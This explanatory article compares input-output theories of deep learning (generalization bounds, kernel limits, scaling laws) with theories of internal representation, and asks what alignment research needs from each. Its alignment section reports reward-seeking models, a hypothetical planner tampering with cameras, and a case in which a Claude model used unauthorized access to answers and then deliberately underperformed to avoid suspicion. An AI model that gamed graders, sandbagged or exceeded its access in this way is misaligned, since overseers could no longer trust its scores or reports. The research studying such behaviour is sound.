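# Input-Output Theories and Theories of Internal Representation in Deep Learning: What AI Alignment Needs From Each

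## Functions, representations and what alignment asks about them

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains artificial neural networks, programs made of many layers of simple numerical units, on large amounts of data. Its best-known products are language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and the procedure finds the numbers that make the network work, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. Some theories of deep learning concern only what the trained network will output and how often it will be wrong, while others concern the internal states that produce those outputs. The difference matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, because several of its central questions seem to be about internal states.

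Mathematically, a network is a function f(x; θ), a rule that assigns an output to every input x. The parameters θ are adjustable numbers, and a large model has billions of them. For a language model, x is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for each possible next token. In the standard network, as Duede (2023) describes it in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function g, such as max(0, z), which turns negative values into zero. If W₁, W₂ and so on are the weights of successive layers, the first layer computes h₁ = g(W₁x), the second computes h₂ = g(W₂h₁), and the last produces the output. The weights are part of θ and stay fixed once training ends, while the lists of numbers h₁, h₂ and so on, called activations, change with every input.

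Training starts from random parameters θ and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss L(θ) fastest, to θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the gradient and η the step size. The loss measures how badly the network does on the training data; for a language model, it is higher the less probability the model gave to the actual next token. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) stresses that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient in this process. But a loss of this kind depends on the parameters only through the network's outputs, so two settings of θ that give the same outputs on the training data have the same loss, even if their activations differ. The training data also cover only a small fraction of possible inputs, so the loss puts almost no direct pressure on how the network handles out-of-distribution inputs,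 which are of kinds that were absent or very rare in training.

An input-output theory predicts only a network's outputs, errors or losses. A representation-level theory predicts which internal variables a network learns, how it encodes them and how they affect its outputs. Simon and colleagues want a theory that covers hidden representations as well as performance, but mostly through coarse aggregate statistics. It is an open question how well such statistics could identify the variables a particular network has learned.

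### What it takes to represent something

Machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate activation a "representation". Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* contrasts this with the term's use in cognitive science, where saying that a system represents something helps to explain what the system does. Harding sets three standards for using the term in this second sense: the activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property.

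Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. The usual measure of information is mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that even high mutual information with a variable does not entail that any state has the role of standing for it. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) points out that the measure is also symmetric, so if the rings carry information about the age, the age carries information about the rings. Requiring that the information be used removes this symmetry. A map of Toronto used only to soak up spilled milk carries plenty of information about the streets, but nobody uses that information to get around.

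The requirement that a representation can be wrong is more contested. Harding wants it because it explains failures. Suppose a language model classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an internal state can misrepresent a word. Yetman drops the requirement, arguing that accuracy and success can occur without each other. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down will fail reliably, while one whose map is right only about the highways may do very well by keeping to them. This counts against the idea that misrepresentation alone explains failure. It is a weaker objection to Harding, who says only that an incorrect state will typically make performance worse and allows exceptions.

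A harder problem is where the standard of correctness comes from. A language model is working well when it correctly predicts a writer's false claim, and *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* points out that measures of information cannot show that one of the model's states is wrong by the model's own standard. For many purposes, it is enough to define a representation as an internal state that carries information about something and that later computation uses because it carries that information, but telling a mistake from a lie also requires a standard of correctness.

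*Emergent World Representations* (2022) tested a claim of this kind with the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps between two of the mover's own. Researchers trained a small language model only to predict legal next moves, using lists of moves that included neither the board nor the rules. They then used probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations, to check whether the model tracked the board. A nonlinear probe could read which squares were black, white or empty, but a linear probe did poorly.

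Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probe had been trained to predict the wrong variable. The network encodes each square as mine, yours or empty, relative to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe for black and white reached about 75 percent accuracy, compared with 62 percent for always guessing a square's most likely state at that point in the game. A linear probe for mine and yours reached 99.6 percent. Such a probe amounts to a set of directions in activation space, so "this square is mine" is a feature of the network, meaning a single variable encoded in its activations, here as a direction.

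High probe accuracy shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. To test use, Nanda and colleagues carried out an intervention, which means changing an internal state and observing the effect on the output. For a square that held an opponent's disc, they added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations at every layer, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 test cases, the predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 when the activations were left alone. After the edit, the network represents the actual game incorrectly and predicts moves that fit the incorrect board, which is a very clear case of misrepresentation. The board representation doesn't fully explain the network's predictions, however. From roughly the middle of the game, the network often computes the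 legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable, so it seems to rely partly on some simpler computation.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr set out the standard scheme for classifying such explanations in *Vision* (1982), using a supermarket cash register as his example. The top level, which he called computational theory, explains what the machine computes and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, and returning an item should cancel its price. The middle level describes how the machine represents numbers and what algorithm it uses to add them. It can represent thirty-seven as 37 in decimal or 100101 in binary, and the choice affects which properties are easy to spot, such as powers of ten in decimal or powers of two in binary.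 The bottom level describes the physical parts, such as wires or gears. A child who adds on paper and carries digits may be using the same algorithm as the register on very different hardware. Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, with a wide choice at each.

Input-output theories belong at Marr's top level, though many of them only describe the mapping, and Marr also required an explanation of why it is the right one. Representation-level theories belong at the middle level, and they come closer to the bottom level when they specify how activations encode a variable.

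Work at the top level can predict a model's behavior without examining its internals. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe a prediction that follows from the training objective alone: a model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that ought to be irrelevant. GPT-4 fit this prediction, counting the letters in a list with 97 percent accuracy when the answer was 30 and 17 percent when it was 29, a less common number.

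An example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) shows what the top level leaves out. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model could produce that answer from a memorized association or in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of the two-step route alongside a shortcut. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento. Their features come from an approximate copy of the network, they call their concept of a feature fuzzy, and researchers dispute whether any such internal description is unique. Still, a model with only the memorized association would have given the same answer to the original question without an intermediate Texas step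 that researchers could change.

Behavior can still provide evidence about the middle level. Marr observed that different algorithms fail in different ways under strain, and he gave up his own first account of how the brain matches the images from two eyes mainly because of experiments on human perception. The stronger view that behavior is all one needs to study is known in psychology as behaviorism. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) argues that most deep learning research still rests on this view.

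### Three questions from alignment

Alignment researchers ask what goal a system represents, meaning what outcome it encodes internally and uses to select its actions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. In levels where the coin is at the right-hand end, this agent behaves just like one that seeks coins. They are concerned with language models that seek the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores outputs during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves identically to a well-aligned one.

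To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues took a late checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They trained two copies of it further, each on a different set of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second set reverses these preferences. Both copies then received a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The copy trained on the first set broke the promise 87 percent of the time, and the copy trained on the second set broke it 9 percent of the time. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The gap is good evidence that beliefs about the grader drive the late model's behavior, but it does not establish the model's goal. As Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, a model would show the gap whether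 it pursued approval as an end or to protect some further aim. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues more generally that reward-seeking, a bundle of context-dependent habits and an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all lead to behavior that scores well in training.

Another question is what latent knowledge a system has, meaning information that it represents and could use but does not report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical system in which a model predicts what cameras will show and a planner picks actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The predictor may then represent the tampering, since it needs to in order to predict the footage, even though the footage it predicts looks fine. Suppose engineers train the system to answer questions about the scene.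 It might learn to translate what the predictor represents into plain answers. Or it might learn what *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls the human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the same observations. Both strategies give the same answers where people can see what is going on, but their answers differ when the camera has been tampered with.

There is some evidence of a gap of this sort in real models, though an innocent one. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used about 1,700 factual questions to test how well three open language models ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. They scored the answers using the models' output probabilities and, separately, a linear probe on the activations. The probe did better by 40 percent on average, ranging from 14 percent for one model to 57 percent for another. For 9 percent of the questions, the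 probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. On those questions, a test that grades answers would give the model the same score as one that had never encountered the fact. The probe shows that the information can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model itself can use it.

The remaining question is whether a system's false statement is a deception, which depends on how the system computed it. The same false sentence can come from a network whose internal state is mistaken, one that imitates a mistaken writer, or one that represents the truth and selects the falsehood for its effect on the listener. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's assessment of its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect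 score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An honest but less able model would get the same middling score. The deception was discovered because the model wrote out its reasoning, which models do not always do. In a later Claude model, Anthropic's monitoring of activations found signs of awareness of a grader in around 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned a grader.

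### How much behavior one might know

"Same behavior" can mean different things, depending on how much behavior someone has seen. At minimum, they have seen a finite sample, such as a model's answers to a set of test questions or the logs of a month's conversations. However large the sample, two systems may agree on all of it and still differ on the next input.

A tester who can query the system at will is much better placed, because each question can depend on the last answer and target a point where two hypotheses disagree. Researchers who suspected that their Othello network had memorized games did something like this. As Yetman recounts, they retrained it on data that lacked a quarter of the tree of possible games, then tested it on games from the whole tree. 99.98 percent of its moves were legal, which a stored list of seen games could hardly explain. But the tester has to think of the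 right input in a limited time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts exactly 100 tokens long, far too many to try them all.

The complete input-output table is an idealization without these limits. It lists a fixed network's output, or output distribution, for every possible input, including every out-of-distribution input and every prompt the system will ever meet in use. Nobody will ever have such a table, but it sets the upper limit on what behavior could reveal. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers, while the table would include the exact probability of every answer, however small, but not the score from their probe. The table for the Othello network lists its output for every sequence of moves, but not what happens when someone adds a vector to its activations partway through. The o3 checkpoint's table also omits the 87 and 9 percent figures, because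 further training had turned the two copies into different networks with their own tables.

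## What input-output theories of learning predict

Theories of learning can predict some properties of a network's complete input-output table without listing its entries. Generalization bounds give an upper limit on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. For extremely wide networks, researchers can calculate the individual outputs. Scaling laws forecast a large model's average loss from experiments on small ones.

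### Generalization bounds

The difference between a network's expected error on new data and its error on the training data is the generalization gap. For the simplest bound on this gap, suppose that training selects one function h from a finite set H, using n examples drawn independently from some distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where |H| is the number of functions in the set.

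*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the proof in two steps. The first step considers a single function chosen before seeing the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, its error on n random examples falls more than ε below its true error rate with probability at most exp(−2nε²). But training picks the function after seeing the data, so it may pick one whose error on those examples is low by chance. The second step therefore adds up this bound over every function in H, which shows that the probability of any of them having such a gap is at most |H| exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

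Computers store each parameter with limited precision, so real networks do form a finite set. A network with a million 16-bit parameters has at most 2^16,000,000 possible settings, which makes ln|H| about 11.1 million. With a million training examples, the bound comes to about 2.35, and the term for δ hardly matters. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound doesn't constrain it, and researchers call such a bound vacuous. Getting it down to 0.1 would take about 550 million examples.

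A deeper problem for bounds that treat every function in H alike is that networks can fit training data with random labels. Newer bounds replace ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)), where researchers fix P, a probability distribution over functions, before training. If P favors functions with short descriptions, ln(1/P(h)) depends mainly on the size of the compressed network, so a network that compresses well gets a tighter bound.

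In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used this idea to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. For a heavily compressed version of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, they proved that the model's top choice for the next token is wrong at most 96.41 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for random guessing. The compressed model often writes ungrammatical text, and the bound for the ordinary GPT-2 is still vacuous. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that a later bound for LLaMA 2 also covers only a compressed version, with weights rounded to 2 bits.

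Bounds have improved a good deal since. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) work through a typical case in which the training loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the bound adds 1.8, while random guessing would give a loss of about 11. Their bound also tightens as models grow, if the training data grow in proportion. However, it covers only fresh draws of the next token after passages already in the training data, not new passages.

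Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bounded the accuracy of billion-parameter models after further training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Their bounds come within 6 to 11 percent of the measured accuracy. To get these bounds, they had to compress what the models learned in this training by a factor of almost 15,000.

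All these guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Zhu and colleagues can extend theirs to a different distribution, but only by testing the model on labeled examples from it. A bound based on levels with the coin at the right-hand end could guarantee a low error rate both for an agent that seeks coins and for the one that learned to run right. The bound depends on the training error, the number of examples and the compressed size of the network, none of which shows what the activations encode.

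### The infinite-width limit and lazy learning

A bound on the error rate doesn't specify which errors the network will make. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, found a setting in which one can calculate the outputs. Suppose training moves the parameters so little from their initial values θ₀ that a straight-line approximation stays accurate:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

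Here ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how sensitive the output for x is to each parameter. These sensitivities depend on x but stay the same throughout training, so the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. The neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀), measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the output for x. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, K approaches a known formula and stays constant during training. The formula depends only on the network's depth, its activation function and the variance of its initial weights.

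If the network trains on n examples xᵢ with targets yᵢ, using squared error and very small steps, its output for any input x then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

Each training example affects the output for x in proportion to its remaining error and its similarity to x under K. This equation has an exact solution. The error splits into independent components that each shrink as exp(−λt), where λ is a number the kernel assigns to that component. Components with large λ are learned first. At the end of training, the output for x is a weighted sum of the similarities K(x, xᵢ), plus a contribution from the random initial network.

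The solution also applies to out-of-distribution inputs, so in this limit the theory comes close to giving the complete input-output table. It doesn't need a theory of learned features because the network hardly learns any. As the layers get wider, training changes each hidden activation less, although these tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. Researchers call this the lazy regime. In the rich regime, the hidden activations change substantially and the network develops features suited to its task.

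The same network can learn in either way. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. Multiplying the larger network's output by 0.1 forces its weights to grow to compensate, and they cluster around the three directions that the smaller network uses. Multiplying the output by 30 leaves the weights almost unchanged, though the loss still falls. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) shows that if a wide network is to train effectively, it has essentially one such setting, which runs from lazy to rich. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that feature learning varies in more ways than this one setting captures.

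The difference between rich and lazy learning also affects behavior. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), networks had to judge whether two symbols were the same. Rich networks learned weights that compare the symbols directly, and they reached the best possible test accuracy once they had trained on enough different symbols. Lazy networks relied on statistical associations and needed far more data. The kernel calculation is exact in a limit where features do not form, so it often overestimates how much data ordinary networks need. Features do form in some solvable models, but each model covers only part of the process.

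### Scaling laws

Scaling laws apply directly to large language models. The most widely used one has the form

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss on new text, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for even the best possible model, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from a series of training runs. If α were 0.3, for example, ten times as many parameters would halve the second term.

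Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so developers can use the formula to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more data. Since α and β are similar, model size and data should grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. An influential early study had concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, so developers trained several early language models on too little text.

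The forecasts' accuracy depends on how carefully researchers fit the law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it at 268 million. No law was visible when they tried only 4 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each size, but the law was accurate when they tried 256. They still warn that extrapolation compounds small errors.

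A fitted law doesn't explain its exponents. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the exponent for models limited by data from two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. Their formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the results for GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models that they trained on two datasets. No theory yet predicts the exponents reliably across realistic settings, but this is about the best case for function-level theory. The formula gave a number that an experiment could have refuted, and checking it didn't require agreement on what counts as a feature.

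Input-output theories may also cover networks with very different internals. Simon and colleagues cite image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical images when they start from the same random noise. A theory of this shared mapping from noise to image could apply to all of them.

However, we often can't predict what a model can do from a forecast of its loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found only 18 on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly or showed no clear trend. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

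Part of the trouble is that the loss is an average over tokens. Suppose 1 percent of the tokens belong to arithmetic problems. A model that does 1 nat worse on those tokens can match another model's loss by doing about 0.01 nats better on the rest, even though it may be much worse at arithmetic. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a predictor that also uses the losses on individual tokens. This predictor did 44 percent better than a standard scaling law at predicting accuracy on 66 tasks, though some of the gain may come from its more flexible form. So the outputs still contain some of the information that the average hides.

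Models with equal loss often have similar abilities. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that Llama and Mamba models with similar losses on the same training data also had similar losses on many other tests, despite their very different architectures. But *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Some models with similar losses performed differently on later tasks, and a few did worse than others with higher losses.

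In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models to fill in missing words in artificial text for which they could calculate the correct probabilities. Models near the lowest possible loss still performed differently on other tasks, both after further training and when a linear probe read the answer from their activations. Averaging can't explain this, because models that close to the minimum must all give almost exactly the correct probabilities, so their input-output behavior on that text is almost the same. Larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss, and performance kept improving with more training after the loss had stopped falling. The probe results show that at least part of the difference is in the representations. Liu and colleagues used simplified text because they couldn't get this close to the minimum loss on real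 text, so the size of the effect in large models trained on ordinary data is less certain.

### Learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues proposed the name "learning mechanics", by analogy with physics, for the broader theory they want, which would cover hidden representations as well as input-output functions. It aims to predict accurately what typically happens rather than give guarantees for the worst case. It includes the kernel limit, scaling laws and the study of the rich regime. Work on the rich regime has already shown how to adjust the learning rate as networks get wider, so that developers can tune a small model and reuse the settings on a large one.

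Some of the regularities that Simon and colleagues collect concern a network's internals directly. In a network trained to sort inputs into classes, the last hidden layer's activations for each class end up tightly clustered around their average, and the averages for the different classes end up at equal distances from one another. Another regularity concerns the first layer's weights W₁:

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ E[∇ₓf(x) ∇ₓf(x)ᵀ].

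The left side shows which directions in the input the first layer amplifies. On the right, ∇ₓf(x) is the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the input, and E is an average over the data. The right side depends only on the function the network computes, so its behavior predicts something about its internals. The rule is approximate and only partly explained, but it is often very accurate about the most important directions. It can't determine what each hidden unit responds to, because rotating the first layer's outputs leaves W₁ᵀW₁ unchanged.

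These regularities describe the geometry of a network's activations and weights, but they don't determine what the activations represent. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to explain meaning on its own, and they want it to work alongside mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the mechanisms inside trained networks. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They list a formal definition of a feature among the field's open problems. Without one, it is hard to see how the theory could predict whether a network will represent something as specific as tampering with a camera.

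## How much a network's function reveals about its inside

How much could researchers work out about a network's activations if they had its complete input-output table? A property is identifiable from the table if systems with the same table never differ in that property. Mathematicians studied this problem for simpler machines decades before deep learning. They found that behavior often determines the internal states of the smallest machine that could produce it, but a real machine isn't always the smallest one possible.

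### Finite automata and linear systems

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, and each symbol moves it from one internal state to another. Its final state determines whether it accepts the string. An automaton that accepts strings with an even number of 1s needs only two states, for "even so far" and "odd so far". A wasteful version could use four states to count the 1s in a cycle (0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0) and accept when the count is 0 or 2. Both automata accept exactly the same strings.

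John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that an automaton's behavior determines the smallest automaton with that behavior. Two strings are equivalent if, whatever one adds to the end of both, the automaton accepts both or rejects both. In the example, 1 and 111 are equivalent, but 1 and 11 are not. Each class of equivalent strings corresponds to one state of the smallest automaton, and any two smallest automata with the same behavior differ only in the names of their states. The table therefore fully determines the two-state machine, but not whether the machine in the box has two states or four. The four-state machine also tracks whether the number of 1s is a multiple of 4.

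The result also depends on which kinds of machines one compares. Nondeterministic automata, which can follow several transitions at once, may have more than one smallest version, each with a different structure. A feed-forward network can behave identically to a recurrent one, which feeds its activations back into itself.

In 1956, Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about an automaton by choosing its inputs and watching its outputs. If the number of states is unknown, no algorithm can decipher every automaton this way, though according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with*, a large share of them can be deciphered.

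Realization theory covers the same problem for systems that change over time in response to an input. Sontag, in *Some Remarks on Input Choices for Biochemical Systems*, works through a small example. The concentration x of some substance decays at rate a and rises with an input u, and an instrument reports y:

dx/dt = −ax + bu,  y = cx.

After a very short pulse of input, the output is cb·exp(−at). An experimenter can find a from how fast the output decays and the product cb from its initial height. No experiment of this kind can give b and c separately, because doubling b and halving c doubles x at every moment but leaves y unchanged, just as if x were measured in different units. If the experimenter could measure x or c directly, they could work out the remaining values.

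When a system has many internal variables, matrices A, B and C replace a, b and c. A theorem going back to Rudolf Kalman shows that two such systems with identical behavior differ only by an invertible matrix T, which turns the state x of one into the state Tx of the other. T can mix the variables, so we can't tell from behavior whether a system stores two quantities separately or as two blends of them. But if a linear probe can read a quantity from one system, another linear probe can read it from the other.

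The theorem requires both systems to be minimal. A system is minimal if inputs can drive it into every internal state (reachability) and any two different states lead to different outputs for some later input (observability). Suppose Sontag's system had another variable, z, that also rises with u but never affects y. The table would stay the same, even though z would record something about the input. The theorem assumes observability, which rules out z, so it doesn't apply to systems that hold information their behavior could never show.

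The table also has to include the right inputs. Sontag describes a different system in which an experimenter cannot determine the decay rate from any number of constant inputs, but can from a single steadily rising one.

### ReLU networks

ReLU is the nonlinear function max(0, z). Two kinds of change to the weights never affect what a ReLU network computes. The first swaps two units in the same layer, along with all their connections. The second multiplies a unit's incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to its weighted sum) by a positive number α and divides its outgoing weights by α, which works because max(0, αz) = α·max(0, z). These changes reorder and rescale a layer's activations without changing the information in them. If no other changes were possible, the complete table of inputs and outputs would determine what information every layer carries.

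For some ReLU networks, the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling of the hidden units. In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) constructed such a network for every architecture with a single output, at least two units in each hidden layer, and layers that never get wider from input to output. They compared each constructed network with almost all networks of the same architecture, excluding degenerate cases such as those with units that exactly cancel each other.

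Phuong and Lampert's proof uses the shape of the function. A ReLU network's output is made of flat pieces, joined at folds where hidden units switch on or off. With two inputs, the folds from first-layer units are straight lines across the plane. Folds from second-layer units bend where they cross a first-layer fold, because the slope of their inputs changes there. If the folds cross often enough, one can work out which layer each came from, and the position of each fold then gives its unit's weights up to scale. Phuong and Lampert built their networks to have enough crossings. In a network with few crossings, a straight fold could have come from either layer.

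Phuong and Lampert's theorem shows that some networks are identifiable, but not that a typical network is. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) notes that networks with additional symmetries fill a region of positive volume in parameter space, so they are not isolated exceptions. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) shows that the amount of redundancy varies across that space. A network's function reveals more when the network uses the smooth function tanh. As Phuong and Lampert recount, Fefferman and Markel showed in 1994 that the function of such a network determines its weights and even its architecture, up to the order and signs of the units.

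Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, give a complete account for networks with two hidden layers, provided that the first is no wider than the input. Degenerate cases aside, identifiability fails only if the second hidden layer's weights and biases show one of three sign patterns:

- A unit has only negative weights and a negative bias. It never switches on, because the activations it receives are never negative.
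- A unit has only positive weights and a positive bias. It is always on, so it leaves no fold.
- Every unit has a positive weight from the same first-layer unit, while its other weights and its bias are negative. This can hide the point where that first-layer unit switches on.

A one-input example shows how a fold can be hidden. The functions

max(0, max(0, x) − 1) and max(0, max(0, x + 0.5) − 1.5)

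both equal max(0, x − 1). The inner unit switches on at 0 in one network and at −0.5 in the other, but the outer unit stays off until x passes 1, so the output shows neither switch. At x = −0.3, the inner unit's activation is 0 in one network and 0.2 in the other. For inputs between −0.5 and 0, one hidden layer carries the exact value of x and the other doesn't, although the two networks have the same table.

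Such cases become rare as the layers get wider. Gegenfurtner and colleagues derive bounds that put the identifiable share of parameter space between 62 and 82 percent for networks with three units in each hidden layer, and between 99.0 and 99.5 percent for networks with ten. These are shares of all possible weights, however, and training doesn't pick weights at random. In deeper networks, each pair of neighboring layers can also be identifiable on its own while the whole network is not.

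Researchers have also recovered weights in practice. Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (*Sequencing the Neurome*, 2024) used 5.5 million queries to reconstruct a network with about 1.6 million parameters. After they allowed for symmetries, no weight was off by more than 0.0001. The general problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for every network. The researchers made it easier by assuming a known architecture, standard random initial weights and training by gradient descent. Their method worked best on networks whose layers gradually narrow, and sometimes failed when the narrowing was too fast or too slow. Language models are thousands of times larger, but the experiment shows how much knowledge of the training process can add to input-output data.

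### The same function with different hidden layers

All these results compare networks of the same size. A network with more units than it needs can compute the same function in more ways. In a small example, the input is two unrelated numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the target is y = x₁. Each network has two hidden units and no nonlinearity.

The lean network's hidden layer holds (x₁, 0), and the carrying network's holds (x₁, x₂). Both have readout weights (1, 0), so both output x₁ for every input. A linear probe on the hidden layer can read x₂ perfectly in the carrying network but not at all in the lean one.

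If a representation has to be used by later computation, the carrying network doesn't represent x₂, since its readout ignores the unit that carries it. But the information still affects what the network could easily learn. Changing the readout weights to (0, 1) is enough to make it output x₂, while the lean network would also need new first-layer weights.

The table also doesn't determine whether a network uses x₂. A canceling network could hold (x₁ + x₂, x₂) in its hidden layer and have readout weights (1, −1). Its output is (x₁ + x₂) − x₂ = x₁, the same as before. Here the readout uses the unit that holds x₂ to cancel x₂ from the sum, so setting that unit to zero changes the output to x₁ + x₂. The same edit has no effect on the carrying network, so an intervention can distinguish the two. None of the three networks is minimal, because a single hidden unit holding x₁ would be enough.

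*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out every way in which a network of this type can fit a dataset as well as possible. The hidden layer is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations but not the output. (The psychologist John Anderson made a similar argument about theories of the mind in 1978.) The hidden layer can also carry input variation that doesn't matter for the task, such as variation in x₂, as long as the readout ignores or cancels it.

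To compare hidden layers, Braun and colleagues calculated how similar the activations are for each pair of inputs, using the dot product. Rotating all the activations together leaves these similarities unchanged. Four families of solutions differ in how much freedom they leave:

| Solutions | What they minimize besides the training error | Similarities between activations | Type of noise they handle best |
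|---|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Can drift | Neither |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map W₂W₁ | Can drift | Noise in the inputs |
| Minimum representation norm | Size of the hidden activations and readout weights | Fixed by the training data | Noise in the weights |
| Minimum weight norm | Size of all the weights | Fixed by the training data | Noise in the inputs |

In the general and least-squares families, the similarities between items' hidden activations can take almost any form. In a task about placing items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found a perfect solution whose hidden activations, when plotted, formed the shape of an elephant. In the minimum-representation-norm family, items that were close together in the hierarchy had similar activations. In the minimum-weight-norm family, the similarities reflected both the hierarchy and the statistics of the inputs.

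Even when the similarities are fixed, the activations can rotate. Braun and colleagues let the weights change at random among equally good solutions. The output stayed constant, but a linear decoder trained on the initial activations soon stopped working.

Networks that compute different functions can also have similar internal representations. Researchers often test whether two networks work alike by predicting one network's activations from the other's. In these simulations, how well the predictions worked depended more on which families the networks belonged to than on whether they computed the same function.

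Noise in the weights can separate networks with identical tables, but noise in the inputs can't, because a noisy input is just another input. If the readout weights change from (1, 0) to (1 + ε₁, ε₂), the lean network's output is off by ε₁x₁, while the carrying network's is off by ε₁x₁ + ε₂x₂ because its unused variable now adds error. Braun and colleagues proved that only minimum-representation-norm solutions minimize the expected loss under noise in the weights. Good performance on new data doesn't favor these solutions, but a penalty on large weights during training can have a similar effect. This may be one reason why separately trained networks often develop similar representations.

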